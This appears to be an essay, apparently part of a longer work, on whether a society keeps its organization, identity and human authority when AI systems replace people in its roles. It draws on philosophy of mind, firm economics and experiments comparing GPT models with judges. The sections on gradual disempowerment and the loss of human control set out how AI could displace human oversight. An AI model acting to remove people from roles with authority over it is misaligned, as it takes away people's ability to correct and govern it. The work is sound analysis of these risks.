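A fuller description would also have to cover how the society would respond to events that never happen, such as a war or famine. Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) that a system's organization at a given time includes what it would have done with a different input or in a different state. An experimenter can feed unusual signals to a neuron and its replacement, but no government would start a famine to test whether a ministry's new software responds as the old staff would have. Years of smooth operation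 would show only how the software handles the situations that arose in that time.

Someone also has to decide what counts as an input, as Block's best-known example shows. In it, the government of China agrees to imitate one human mind for an hour. Each of a billion people receives a two-way radio and a simple rule, such as "if the satellites show the letter G and this signal arrives, send that signal and change the letter to M". Together they control an artificial body by radio, and their states depend on one another by the same rules as the states of the mind they imitate.

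A flood on the Yangtze could wreck this system, although no flood inside a skull could do the same to a person. Block replies that whoever specifies a system decides what counts as its inputs. Here the inputs are signals in the artificial body's nerves, so the flood is a malfunction, like a saboteur jamming tape into a computer. For China as a country, however, a flood is an input that the government is there to deal with. The same billion people would therefore belong to two systems with different organizations, and a handover could preserve one and disrupt the other.

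### The grain problem

Chalmers asks for a description of a system's organization that is detailed enough to determine its behavioural dispositions. A person's behaviour is what she does and says. A country's behaviour might be its treaties, exports and wars, but two countries could match in all of those and treat their own inhabitants quite differently. Anyone who cares about the inhabitants will want to count what happens to them as part of the country's behaviour, which means describing the society person by person.

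At that level of detail, though, no society keeps the same organization for even a day, because people are born, die, move house and change jobs. In 2020 Italians voted to cut their parliament from 945 members to 600. Today's Italy is therefore not an isomorph of the Italy of 2019, but few people would conclude that Italy has ceased to exist.

In *Politics*, Aristotle uses a much coarser standard. He thinks a state remains the same chiefly when it has the same constitution, meaning the arrangement of its offices, above all the highest ones. Its inhabitants may be the same or entirely different. He compares them to performers in a chorus, since the same performers can form a tragic chorus one day and a comic one the next. On this view, an AI could replace every official in Athens and leave the state the same. But the arrangement of offices doesn't determine how officials make decisions.

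Lasagni proposes an intermediate view: a group can survive changes of structure within certain "flexibility margins", which depend on the social facts that originally gave the group its structure. She leaves open how to identify those facts and whether the group survives when they change too.

Sameness within a margin is closer than exact isomorphism to how people think about countries, but it damages the civilizational argument. Unlike exact sameness, it doesn't carry over from step to step. Each stage of a handover could lie within the margins of the stage before it, while the last stage lies far outside those of the first. A defender of the argument must also choose how much detail the description of a society's organization should include. A handover can easily preserve the organization under a coarse description, but little follows from that. A good deal might follow if the organization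 stayed the same in fine detail, but societies don't preserve that much even without AI.

### Whether a society has experiences

The fading argument is about experience, so it applies directly to a society only if the society has experiences. Block doubted that his imagined nation of people linked by radio had any, and Chalmers replied with the series of cases in which people replace a brain's neurons one by one.

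Block's position is more compatible with this reply than it looks. He describes explorers who settle in a distant region where matter is made of tiny people in spaceships imitating the behaviour of electrons and protons. As the explorers eat and breathe, their bodies gradually come to be made of this matter. Block believes they could still think and feel pain, because their synapses would work as before. He therefore accepts that a conscious being could have conscious beings as parts. He says the important factor seems to be how the parts' minds contribute to the functioning of the whole.

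But an ordinary society, unlike Block's nation or Chalmers's population, doesn't copy a brain, so we would need some other reason to think it has experiences.

*If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel 2014) starts from the materialist view that people are conscious because of the way their matter is arranged. Most materialists also think that rabbits are conscious, and that intelligent aliens with very different bodies could be. Schwitzgebel imagines two such species. The supersquids have brains spread over a thousand detachable limbs, which communicate by light signals while roaming the sea. The antheads look like woolly mammoths and appreciate Shakespeare, but their heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons. If both species are conscious, then the parts of a conscious being can be physically separate, and can themselves be animals.

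Schwitzgebel argues that the United States has the features that materialists usually consider important. It responds flexibly to threats, pursues goals, monitors itself through bodies such as the Census Bureau, and issues statements about its own positions. Its members also exchange a lot of information. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and an eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If one three-hundredth of the stimulation of those cells counts as communication from other people, the total is also 10¹⁴. He concedes that people's attention filters out nearly all of this, but says the same is true of much of the traffic between neurons.

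Chalmers suggested an objection to Schwitzgebel in correspondence, without endorsing it. The country's abilities may come mostly from its individual members and only slightly from the relations among them. Similarly, an anthead with only two intelligent beings in its hump, who talk to each other and steer, might not be a third conscious being. Schwitzgebel answers that much of a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may likewise come from its visual subsystems, which then pass their results on. Christian List rejects group consciousness on the basis of integrated information theory. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues in response that groups could in principle be integrated enough to be conscious, though their consciousness would probably be very unlike that of their members.

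François Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, offers another way to avoid that conclusion. As Schwitzgebel summarizes it, a large entity is not conscious if the only reason it acts as though it were conscious is that it contains smaller conscious beings who have the whole in mind, such as an army officer who thinks about what the United States should do. Part of Schwitzgebel's reply is to imagine beings who behave identically but have no consciousness replacing the entire population, and to ask whether any role in the country really *requires* consciousness. This amounts to a complete like-for-like handover. The case also matters for the civilizational argument, because if a country's consciousness depends on whether its parts are conscious, a handover could change the country's consciousness without changing its organization, and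 organizational invariance would be false for countries.

Schwitzgebel isn't sure whether he has given a reason to believe that the United States is conscious, a challenge to materialists, or a reason to distrust theorizing about such cases. His argument makes the idea hard to dismiss, but it gives little help to someone who hopes that a civilization will survive a handover. The stream of experience he describes would be additional to the experiences of the citizens, and preserving it would not make up for 300 million people ceasing to feel anything.

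### Four things a handover might preserve

People who say that a civilization would survive might mean that it would still contain conscious, valuable lives, that it would be the same civilization, that it would still respond to human interests, or that humans would still have authority over it.

The organization that matters for conscious lives is that of each mind, and an AI can do someone's job without copying the organization of that person's mind. The AI's testimony might not show whether it has experiences. Block observes that the best explanation of his imagined nation's screams and winces is that somebody designed it to mimic us. The same explanation could apply to an AI that learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Much of what makes a life valuable also happens outside any consequential role, in friendships and on days off. A handover could improve or ruin that part of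 people's lives without changing the description of which roles make which decisions.

The identity of a civilization depends more on its organization, at least if Aristotle is right. Ritchie's *Same people, different group* also treats social structure as central to people's ordinary concepts of groups. But organization isn't enough even here. An exact duplicate of Norway on another planet would be a second Norway, so a society's historical connection to its past must matter too. Aristotle also separates the question of whether a state is still the same state after a change of government from the question of whether it should keep its engagements. In his day, some people refused to honour contracts after a tyrant fell, on the ground that the tyrant, not the state, had made them.

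Organization comes closest to settling whether a society is responsive to human interests. A society is responsive if its decisions would change in the right way when people's needs changed. This is a matter of how outputs depend on inputs, so a complete specification of the organization would include it, provided that it mentions people's needs and what happens to them. The specification would also have to include Block's hypothetical cases. Aristotle contrasts a household, where the head governs for the good of its members, with a master's rule over a slave. The master looks after the slave only because his own rule would end if the slave died. The two arrangements might look alike for years and still differ in what would happen if the ruler no longer needed the ruled. That difference is why some writers worry about implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because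 they need people to run.

Human authority is different again, because functional organization doesn't depend on who or what fills each role. If AI systems filled every consequential role, humans would have no authority, even if each replacement were perfect. Keeping human authority requires keeping people in some roles that matter, such as those with the power to dismiss an AI and appoint another. Aristotle defined a citizen as someone who shares in judging and holding office, and he thought that a person excluded from the honours of the state was no better than an alien. By that standard, a society would have no human citizens after a complete handover, even if the handover were benevolent and the society well run.

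A handover could therefore succeed in one respect and fail in another. A wise AI government might look after people better than they had looked after themselves. Whether that would count as survival depends on which of the four someone cares about, and showing that the old and new societies are isomorphic wouldn't settle the question.

### No counterpart to Joe

Chalmers's reductio depends on Joe, a single subject who both has the fading experience and judges it to be vivid. A half-replaced society has no obvious counterpart to Joe. If the society has no experiences of its own, there is no subject at that level to be mistaken about them. If it does, its judgments about itself presumably take the form of official statements, surveys and speeches. Chalmers could say that rational people are generally right about what they are experiencing, but nobody has comparable evidence about countries,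 and it would not be strange for a government to declare the nation contented when it isn't.

A society has many separate observers. Neurons have no opinions about what their neighbours are made of, but people notice when a bank no longer employs anyone, and they complain, write articles and vote. Chalmers could tell Searle that the brain had no room for the belief "I am going blind", but the people who remain in a society can come to believe that something is going wrong.

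Observers also make exact replacement harder. Suppose an AI doctor gives exactly the advice the human doctor would have given. If patients know it is an AI, some will trust the advice less, and others will tell it things they would never have told a person. To be a strict like-for-like replacement, the AI would have to pass as human with everyone it dealt with.

Observers can miss things. Aristotle repeats a story that Babylon had been in enemy hands for three days before part of its population found out. In a handover, the observers may also be replaced. If AI systems take over from journalists, auditors, statisticians and judges, a report that the society is doing well is good evidence only if the new observers notice and disclose what the old ones would have, which is part of what is in doubt. People born after the handover would have no memory of anything else. Human testimony about a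 handover is therefore most useful while people in many different positions still remember how things worked before.

### A committee of three

A small example shows how replacements that look harmless seat by seat can change an institution. Three people decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three members are right or exactly two are, so its accuracy is

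0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, or 89.6%.

Any one member casts the deciding vote when the other two disagree. The chance of that is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%.

Now an AI replaces one member. It is also right 80% of the time, independently of the others, so both figures stay the same. Then an exact copy of that AI replaces a second member. Each member is still right 80% of the time, but the two AIs always vote together, so they always form the majority. The committee's accuracy falls to 80%. The remaining person keeps her seat, her papers and her vote, but her chance of casting the deciding vote falls from 32% to zero.

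Real AI systems need not be exact copies. Suppose the second AI repeats the first one's vote with probability *c* and otherwise votes independently, with the same 80% accuracy. The committee's accuracy is then 0.8*c* + 0.896(1 − *c*), and the chance that the person's vote decides the outcome is 0.32(1 − *c*).

| Chance *c* that the second AI repeats the first | Committee's accuracy | Person's chance of deciding |
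|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 32% |
| 0.25 | 87.2% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 84.8% | 16% |
| 0.75 | 82.4% | 8% |
| 1 | 80% | 0% |

Shared errors make the committee less accurate, but better AIs could make up for the loss. Two identical AIs that were each right 95% of the time would make the committee right 95% of the time, well above the original 89.6%. The person would still never decide anything. If being right means choosing what is best for people, this committee would be more responsive to human interests than the original, even though people would have lost their authority over it.

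The example leaves out discussion. In a real committee, the person might persuade the AIs before they voted, and if the AIs were copies of each other, an argument that convinced one would probably convince both. She would then regain some influence, but only as long as the AIs chose to listen.

A defender of the civilizational argument can fairly reply that functional organization includes the full rule for how each component responds, not just its average accuracy. A true isomorph of the second member would vote as she would have voted on every question, so it would make her mistakes rather than the first AI's. If her votes were partly random, it would need its own source of randomness. The votes would then remain independent, and neither figure would change. The example refutes only the claim that matching each member's accuracy is enough.

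By this standard, even the first replacement wasn't like-for-like. The first AI was right as often as the person it replaced, but not always on the same questions. The two would vote differently on 32% of questions, and the other members would split on 32%, so the committee would reach a different verdict on 0.32 × 0.32, or about 10%, of questions. For some purposes that wouldn't matter, since the new verdicts are right just as often, but it would matter to a defendant whose case was among the 10%.

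Moravec's surgeon, who matches individual signals, would have caught the problem. An employer who compares average scores would not, and would approve both AIs.

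## Economic and social theory: why replacement by AI tends to change the organization

The employer who compares average scores keeps the committee's three seats and majority vote. Economists who study how firms adopt AI give reasons to think that many employers would change this structure too. They rarely use the term "functional organization", but they model who decides what, on what information, and how one decision depends on another, all of which must stay fixed for the civilizational argument to work.

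### When one decision changes

*AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) models a firm with two linked decisions, using a shop as its running example. One employee chooses what to recommend to each customer, and another chooses what to stock. The first doesn't know what each customer wants, so she always recommends the bestseller, which is the right choice for the customer with probability ρ. The second can't see her recommendations, but he can predict them because they never change, so he always stocks the bestseller.

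Now suppose the recommendations come from an AI that knows exactly what each customer wants. Its recommendations are always right, but they vary by customer. The second employee's best guess is still the bestseller, so the recommended product is in stock only with probability ρ.

Suppose a right recommendation is worth α and having the recommended product in stock is worth γ. If the two values add up, the AI changes the shop's expected return from ρα + γ to α + ργ. The difference is (1 − ρ)(α − γ), so the shop is worse off whenever γ is larger than α.

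Agrawal and his co-authors call such a shop modular, because each right decision earns something even if the other is wrong. A non-modular business earns β, which is more than α + γ, when both decisions are right, and nothing otherwise. StitchFix, for example, chooses clothes and ships them to its customers, and it earns nothing from a garment that comes back, however efficiently it bought and shipped it. The AI alone doesn't help such a business, because the two decisions still match only with probability ρ.

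Both businesses do better if the second employee receives a message, at cost c, whenever the recommendation isn't the bestseller. The table uses the made-up values ρ = 0.6, α = 2, γ = 3, β = 8 and c = 0.5.

| Arrangement | Return if modular | Return if non-modular |
|---|---|---|
| A person always recommends the bestseller | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| An AI recommends, without messages | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| An AI recommends, with messages | 4.8 | 7.8 |

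Although the AI does the job better than the person it replaced, without messages it leaves one business poorer and the other no richer. The gain comes from a new connection between two jobs, which is a reorganization. A like-for-like replacement would keep recommending the bestseller and disturb nobody, but the owner's only reason to buy it would be to save a wage.

The model's assumptions make disturbance likely. The second employee can't observe the recommendations, and there are so many products that he never matches one by luck. Real shops may tolerate more mismatch. Agrawal and his co-authors discuss the economist Timothy Bresnahan's argument that Amazon could change its recommendation engine without changing much else, because customers often accept an available second-best product.

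Goldfarb uses the term "point solution" for a machine that replaces one human task in an existing workflow. IET's *The AI revolution may take longer than you think* quotes him describing a "system solution" as one where AI makes new workflows possible. Banks' use of AI to detect fraud is close to a point solution, because detection has improved but the surrounding procedure has hardly changed.

Better predictions can also divide people who used to agree. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb discuss an AI that predicted heart attacks better than doctors did, which Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer built from the records of about 246,000 emergency visits. An unsure doctor can order a stress test for about $4,000 before resorting to cardiac catheterization, which is invasive and costs about $28,000. Under the paper's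 illustrative payoffs for doctors and administrators, both prefer to start with the stress test if a patient has a 15% chance of a heart attack, and both would go straight to catheterization at 99%. At 50%, the doctor still wants the stress test, but the administrator wants to skip it.

So if the AI separates patients who all seemed to have a 15% risk into some with almost no risk and others with a 50% risk, it creates a dispute between doctors and administrators that the old uncertainty had prevented. The administrators could stop offering stress tests, but the doctors would resist, and the hospital might need new billing procedures or liability protection to win them over. It might also decide the AI isn't worth the trouble. The payoffs are invented, so the example shows only that such a conflict is possible.

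### Replacing steps in blocks

Chalmers's surgeon can replace any neuron regardless of what has happened to its neighbours. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an employer may not be able to treat tasks that way. Its example is a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If an AI does one of these steps, a person has to check the result, but if it does several in a row, the person checks only the last result.

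Suppose a check takes an hour, the AI gets each step right 90% of the time, and the worker makes it start again whenever a check fails. She could do the analysis herself in half an hour. If the AI only drafts the report, she spends 60/0.9, or about 67 minutes, on checks. If it also does the analysis and one check covers both steps, both succeed 81% of the time, and she spends about 74 minutes. If the analysis were the only step to assign, it would make sense for her to do it, because checking the AI's version would take more than twice as long. But if the AI is already drafting the report, giving it the analysis too adds only about seven minutes of checking.

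Whether AI takes over one step therefore depends on who does the steps around it. A small improvement in AI may change nothing until it becomes worthwhile to automate a longer chain of steps, and then the firm may reassign several at once. This would skip some of the intermediate stages that the neuron-replacement argument relies on. It would also remove chances to notice mistakes, since nobody would look at the analysis before it went into the report.

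Demirer and his co-authors treat the boundaries between jobs as fixed in the short run. Over a longer period firms can redraw them, but the theory doesn't determine whether jobs become broader or narrower. AI reduces the skill needed for the remaining work, which makes it cheaper to give one person a broad job. It may also make it cheaper to pass work between people, which favours narrow jobs.

### Workers that can be copied

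The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines a company in which AIs do all the work and management. He is 25% sure his picture is roughly right. He thinks most people focus too much on how clever each AI will be and overlook what digital workers can do collectively.

Copying would transform hiring, because a firm with one excellent AI engineer could run thousands more for the price of the computing. It could also copy whole teams that are known to work well together. Copying would transform management even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee some 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI version of him could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers and review every product and negotiation.

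Merging would let a central AI absorb what all its copies had learned, whereas Pichai relies on filtered reports and summaries. The copies could also exchange internal representations directly instead of writing to one another. Scaling means putting more computing power into the roles where it is worth the expense, and Patel suggests that it might make sense for Google to spend $100 billion a year on its AI chief executive. Distillation, which trains a smaller model to reproduce some of a larger one's abilities, would provide cheap specialists. A successful firm could also copy itself, which human firms find very hard because their culture and know-how depend on particular people.

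Almost none of this is like-for-like replacement. If an AI reproduced each of Google's middle managers exactly, the company would keep 30,000 separate judgments about what is worth reporting upwards. Patel's firm gains its advantage by getting rid of those separate judgments. It would also be prone to shared errors, since a misjudgment by the AI chief executive could appear in every department at once. Patel assumes that the copies all pursue the company's profits, which removes the problem of employees with other aims. But he expects shareholders to have more trouble overseeing the firm, because the AI managers would know everything about the business and its owners would know no more than they do today. He also thinks the firm would still need profits and losses to correct its internal plans.

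Patel expects firms to grow, following Ronald Coase's theory that a firm expands when coordinating work internally becomes cheaper. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, make this more precise by separating competence, or how well agents do their tasks, from coordination, or how well they work together. In their numerical example, each worker in a firm of m workers produces

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1),

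where L is the firm's competence and y its average coordination. The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the cost of having more colleagues to keep track of. For y below 1, output per worker is highest when the firm has

1.75/(1 − y) − 1

workers. That is six workers if y is 0.75, about 16 if it is 0.9, and 174 if it is 0.99. Once y reaches 1 there is no best size, and a bigger firm always produces more per worker. L doesn't appear in the formula, so agents who are merely better at their tasks raise output without changing the best size.

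The example also shows that an employer who relies on individual test scores would miss the value of a coordinator. Three coders and three writers together produce about 83 units. When the firm adds a coordinator who is as bad at coding as the writers and as bad at writing as the coders, output rises to 91, even though she would come last in any test of individual skill. An AI that matched her scores could easily fail to coordinate the team.

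Imas and his co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, describe their scenarios as possibilities rather than forecasts. They judge that current AI systems coordinate fairly poorly, citing research in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. Copies of one model might eventually coordinate much better, because they can share their complete working state. Patel's argument about a giant firm depends on that improvement as well as on highly capable individual AIs.

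### Who gets to decide

A person can also keep her job but lose the power to make decisions in it. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because no planner can gather what people on the spot know, such as which lorries are half empty or what a regular customer likes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* what happens to this argument if AI can gather much of that knowledge.

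Their model has two café managers and a headquarters. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party what it adds by joining, averaged over all the orders in which the three could join. A manager who owns her café could still earn something if talks with headquarters broke down, so she has more reason to make the effort. A headquarters that owns both cafés can coordinate them.

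Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and let *a* be the fraction of the uncoordinated value that she could obtain alone. Leaving out what is common to both arrangements, her incentive is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and to 1/6 + *a*/2 if she owns hers. Central ownership is therefore certain to produce more in total if

λ > 1 + 3*a*.

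If she could obtain a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to raise the value of her effort by more than 60%.

Hayek's argument is modeled as an assumption that a café is useless without local knowledge, which its manager can't pass on. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning a café whose manager has left, and total output is higher if the managers own their cafés. AI weakens this result in two ways. First, sales records, transcripts and machine learning turn local knowledge into data that headquarters can own, so the condition above applies again.

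The other channel is processing capacity. Suppose there are N cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them. If the cafés are alike, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + *a*(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With a hundred cafés and *a* = 0.2, coordination must multiply the value of effort by about 12 if headquarters can follow only ten cafés. If AI lets headquarters follow all hundred, coordination needs to multiply it by just over 1.2.

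Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention an early case from the 1980s, when the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used an expert system at headquarters to prescribe when each shop should mix dough, what it should bake and when it should give out free samples. The chain's co-founder, Debbi Fields, said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Every shop still had a manager, but the manager no longer made most of the decisions that had been part of the job.

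Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several of the model's limits. Some knowledge is hard to put into words or concerns cases too rare to leave much data. A rover on Mars has to act before instructions from Earth can reach it. The law may require a human pilot or doctor, and people may want a human judge even where the law doesn't require one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect many of these exceptions to shrink as AI improves, though they think local decisions may remain valuable in turbulent times. AI could also help local managers work independently if headquarters' own knowledge becomes portable.

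The ownership stage is less realistic because the parties in it cooperatively choose whatever arrangement produces the most in total. A real headquarters with enough bargaining power might take over decisions even when that made the business less productive, and well-organized managers might block a takeover that would have made it more productive.

### A taxpayer, a customer and someone who can refuse

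*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people keep institutions roughly in line with their interests in two ways. They do it explicitly when they vote, boycott a company or choose what to buy. There is also implicit alignment, which comes from institutions needing people's work and cooperation. It is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society whose institutions could do without them.

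Suppose a country's ten million workers each pay $10,000 a year in tax. AI systems then take over all their jobs and do them identically, and the government collects the same $100 billion from the profits of the companies that own the AIs. It can afford the same services as before. But a strike or emigration by a tenth of the workers would have cost the government $10 billion before the handover, and would now cost it nothing. A country's organization includes what would happen in such hypothetical cases, so it has changed even in a year when the accounts look the same.

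Workers replaced by AI were also customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and most people's spending money comes from work. If the government replaced their wages with a universal income, businesses would again have a reason to serve them. But citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them for revenue. Kulveit and his co-authors describe this as shifting the burden, since protecting people in the economy would require the state to keep acting in their interest.

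Officials, police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders, and a government that has antagonized them may fall. A soldier's willingness to refuse some orders is part of how she does her job, so a strict like-for-like replacement would refuse the same ones. But a government might buy AI soldiers precisely because they wouldn't refuse. Paying taxes and buying groceries, by contrast, are not part of anyone's job, so even an AI that perfectly reproduced a worker's performance would do neither.

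The closest existing comparison is with "rentier states", which depend on revenue from oil or similar sources and are often less responsive to their citizens. This is suggestive evidence at best. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, though its citizens also pay high taxes. Being needed also doesn't guarantee good treatment, since slaveholders needed the people they enslaved. The more defensible claim is that people whose cooperation is needed have something to withhold.

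Kulveit and his co-authors think competition would speed up the replacement of people by AI. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't, and states would fear falling behind their rivals. Companies that profited from AI could then lobby for laws that favoured further replacement. Something similar might happen in culture. An ideology that ruins the people who hold it has tended to die out with them, but it could last longer if AI systems were spreading it.

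### Resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual decline are too smooth because they include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. Technological change has often provoked organized opposition. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects conflict between groups whose living depends on AI and groups it has displaced.

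He also expects countries to diverge. Early choices can be hard to reverse, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over track width. The United States, China and the European Union already regulate AI differently, so a handover might go far in one place and stall in another. Fear of a coming breakthrough might even change society before the breakthrough arrived, a change Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

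His criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and his co-authors consider redistribution, regulation and democratic reform, and explain why each might fail. But he is right that they give little attention to strikes and revolts, and that their arguments don't justify much confidence in a single worldwide path. He concedes that his own mechanisms aren't a predictive model, that suppressed uprisings can entrench whoever is in power, and that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

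The timing of resistance probably matters a great deal. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If implicit alignment is real, a handover makes strikes less effective as it proceeds, so people would have the most leverage while they still did much of the work. Even successful resistance can change the organization. For example, a union that wins a rule requiring human approval of every AI decision has created a new role.

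### Why firms might keep the old arrangement

Employers have good reasons to fit AI into existing jobs and change as little as possible. In *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026) distinguish using AI to help with tasks, automating those tasks inside the old workflow, and rebuilding the workflow around AI. They think most organizations are still using AI to help with tasks, and that coding is among the first fields to show signs of rebuilding.

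One obstacle is accountability, because a firm that gives an AI real authority needs to know who will be liable for its mistakes and how a customer can appeal. Another is compatibility. Most business software is designed for a person to read a screen and fill in a form, so an AI that does the same can be used immediately, while a new system requires changes to everything connected to it. Managers also have quarterly targets to meet, and rebuilding a profitable business is expensive and risky.

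Existing safeguards can have a similar effect. *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2024) points out that many procedures exist to cope with uncertainty and help people coordinate. A firm that relies on fixed rules may gain little from better predictions unless it can easily change the rules too.

Only some of these pressures favour like-for-like replacement. Compatibility does, because an AI is easier to adopt if it fits the role of the person it replaces. A law that requires a doctor's signature keeps the doctor in her job, but the AI's judgment may still replace hers if she comes to sign whatever it recommends.

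Rothschild and colleagues at Microsoft Research doubt that firms can automate their existing workflows for long without rebuilding them, because a new competitor without old systems will eventually show that a rebuilt workflow is better. This is plausible for retailers and software companies. A court or a tax office has no such competitor, so it could keep its old procedures much longer, unless its government saw automation as a way to keep up with other countries.

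### Where theory runs out

The theories disagree about what the new organization would look like. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and less local autonomy. Imas and his co-authors find that firms could shrink as AI becomes more competent, grow suddenly once it coordinates well enough, and shrink again when a few agents can supply the whole market. Demirer and his co-authors can't say whether jobs will become broader or narrower. *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) treats the future structure of companies as a set of open questions, each with its own measurement problems.

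Much of the disagreement is about quantities that can't be worked out without measurement. To apply the café model to a chain of hospitals, a researcher would have to measure how much each hospital gains from central direction and how well its managers would do without it. To apply the shop model, she would need to know how often the AI departs from the usual choice and whether the people who depend on that choice find out in time. The models also deal with profit or total output, and there is no agreed equivalent for courts, families and elections. Even a well-tested theory of the firm would therefore leave much of a civilizational handover unexplained.

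## Experiments that put AI in human roles

The economic models describe firms in general. Finding out whether a particular AI would do what a person did in the same position requires giving both the same problem and comparing the results. Researchers have done this with judges, survey respondents, commuters and writers, mostly using large language models, the kind of AI that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT.

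An AI can match people in one way but not in another. It might make the same decisions as people on average but differ from every individual. One copy might also pass as an ordinary member of a group that fifteen copies would disrupt.

### Two cases for the judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide an appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment by the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn. The case came from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the appeal depended on whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes.

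The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant's character. Some participants received a real precedent that supported the conviction, and others received one that supported reversing it. The defendant was either remorseful and had later worked for reconciliation, or was unrepentant and mocked the tribunal. His character was supposed to be legally irrelevant, though Posner and Saran note that a judge might take remorse as evidence about his intent.

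GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group, including 91 law students who had also decided the case, upheld the conviction.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Judges | Law students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports conviction | 98% | 65% | 92% |
| Precedent supports reversal | 76% | 86% | 60% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 90% | 56% | 77% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 84% | 93% | 77% |

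Precedent influenced GPT-4o's decisions and the defendant's character had no significant effect, while the reverse was true for the judges. When the precedent supported convicting a sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, compared with 40% of the time for the judges. The judges even upheld more convictions when the precedent opposed conviction, probably by chance in a small sample. Three judges wrote explanations that contradicted their votes.

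None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their explanations, though it apparently affected their decisions. A replacement trained on their written opinions would therefore have no direct record of it. Posner and Saran suspect that language models have learned the official account of judging, in which judges simply apply the law, because most texts describe it that way. The same problem could arise in any role where people don't write down, or don't know, why they do what they do.

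Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. When they told it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should be too, it still treated the defendant's later good works as irrelevant to his guilt. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should look beyond formal rules, it gave the same verdict and added policy reasons. Asked to predict the votes of 25 federal judges, it predicted that 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction in every version of the case. Sympathy affected its answers only when they asked it to assess the trial court as a legal scholar, and then it agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic.

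Newer models didn't generally decide more like the judges. In 12 of 14 further tests with various models and settings, the AI's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Google's Gemini 3 Pro could read the full case documents, whereas GPT-4o had needed summaries of the longest ones. Yet Gemini's rate of upholding convictions differed from the judges' by about 60 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for GPT-4o.

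American judges rarely hear war crimes appeals, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated the exercise with a car accident. A driver had badly injured his friend, whose damages for pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life came to $750,000. Kansas law would limit that award to $250,000, while Nebraska law had no limit. Wyoming courts had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experiment's designers took to mean the state where both friends lived.

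GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 of its runs. The 61 federal judges who had decided the case earlier gave that answer 52% of the time. The judges seem to have disliked the limit on damages, since they applied it in 31% of cases although the law called for it in 46%.

GPT-4.1, an older model, had the overall score closest to the judges', following the law 50% of the time. But it got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, while the judges tended to do better in Wyoming. Anyone choosing a replacement for the judges by overall score alone would have picked a model that behaved quite differently from them.

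### Whether a different decision is a worse one

Posner and Saran think GPT-4o probably judged less well than the professionals in the war crimes case. Their main reason is that it decided like the students, and few people would say students make better judges. That reason seems insufficient, because students could be worse at judging overall and still be right to ignore a defendant's charm in this case.

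The judges' departures from the law might not all be mistakes either. Posner and Saran argue that South Dakota's standard leaves room for discretion, so a judge who applied the law of the accident's location may have been using that discretion. They also note that 14 state supreme courts have struck down limits on damages of this kind. Judges who resist a rule they think unjust may help correct the law. Replacing them with GPT-5 might remove that source of correction, but it might also remove a good deal of arbitrary variation between courtrooms.

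It is easier to say who did better in narrower tasks. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study of bail in New York, where judges were legally allowed to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. In that study, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a machine-learning model could cut jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime. The model would be a poor like-for-like replacement for the judges because it would decide some cases differently, but the defendants it kept out of jail would presumably welcome the difference.

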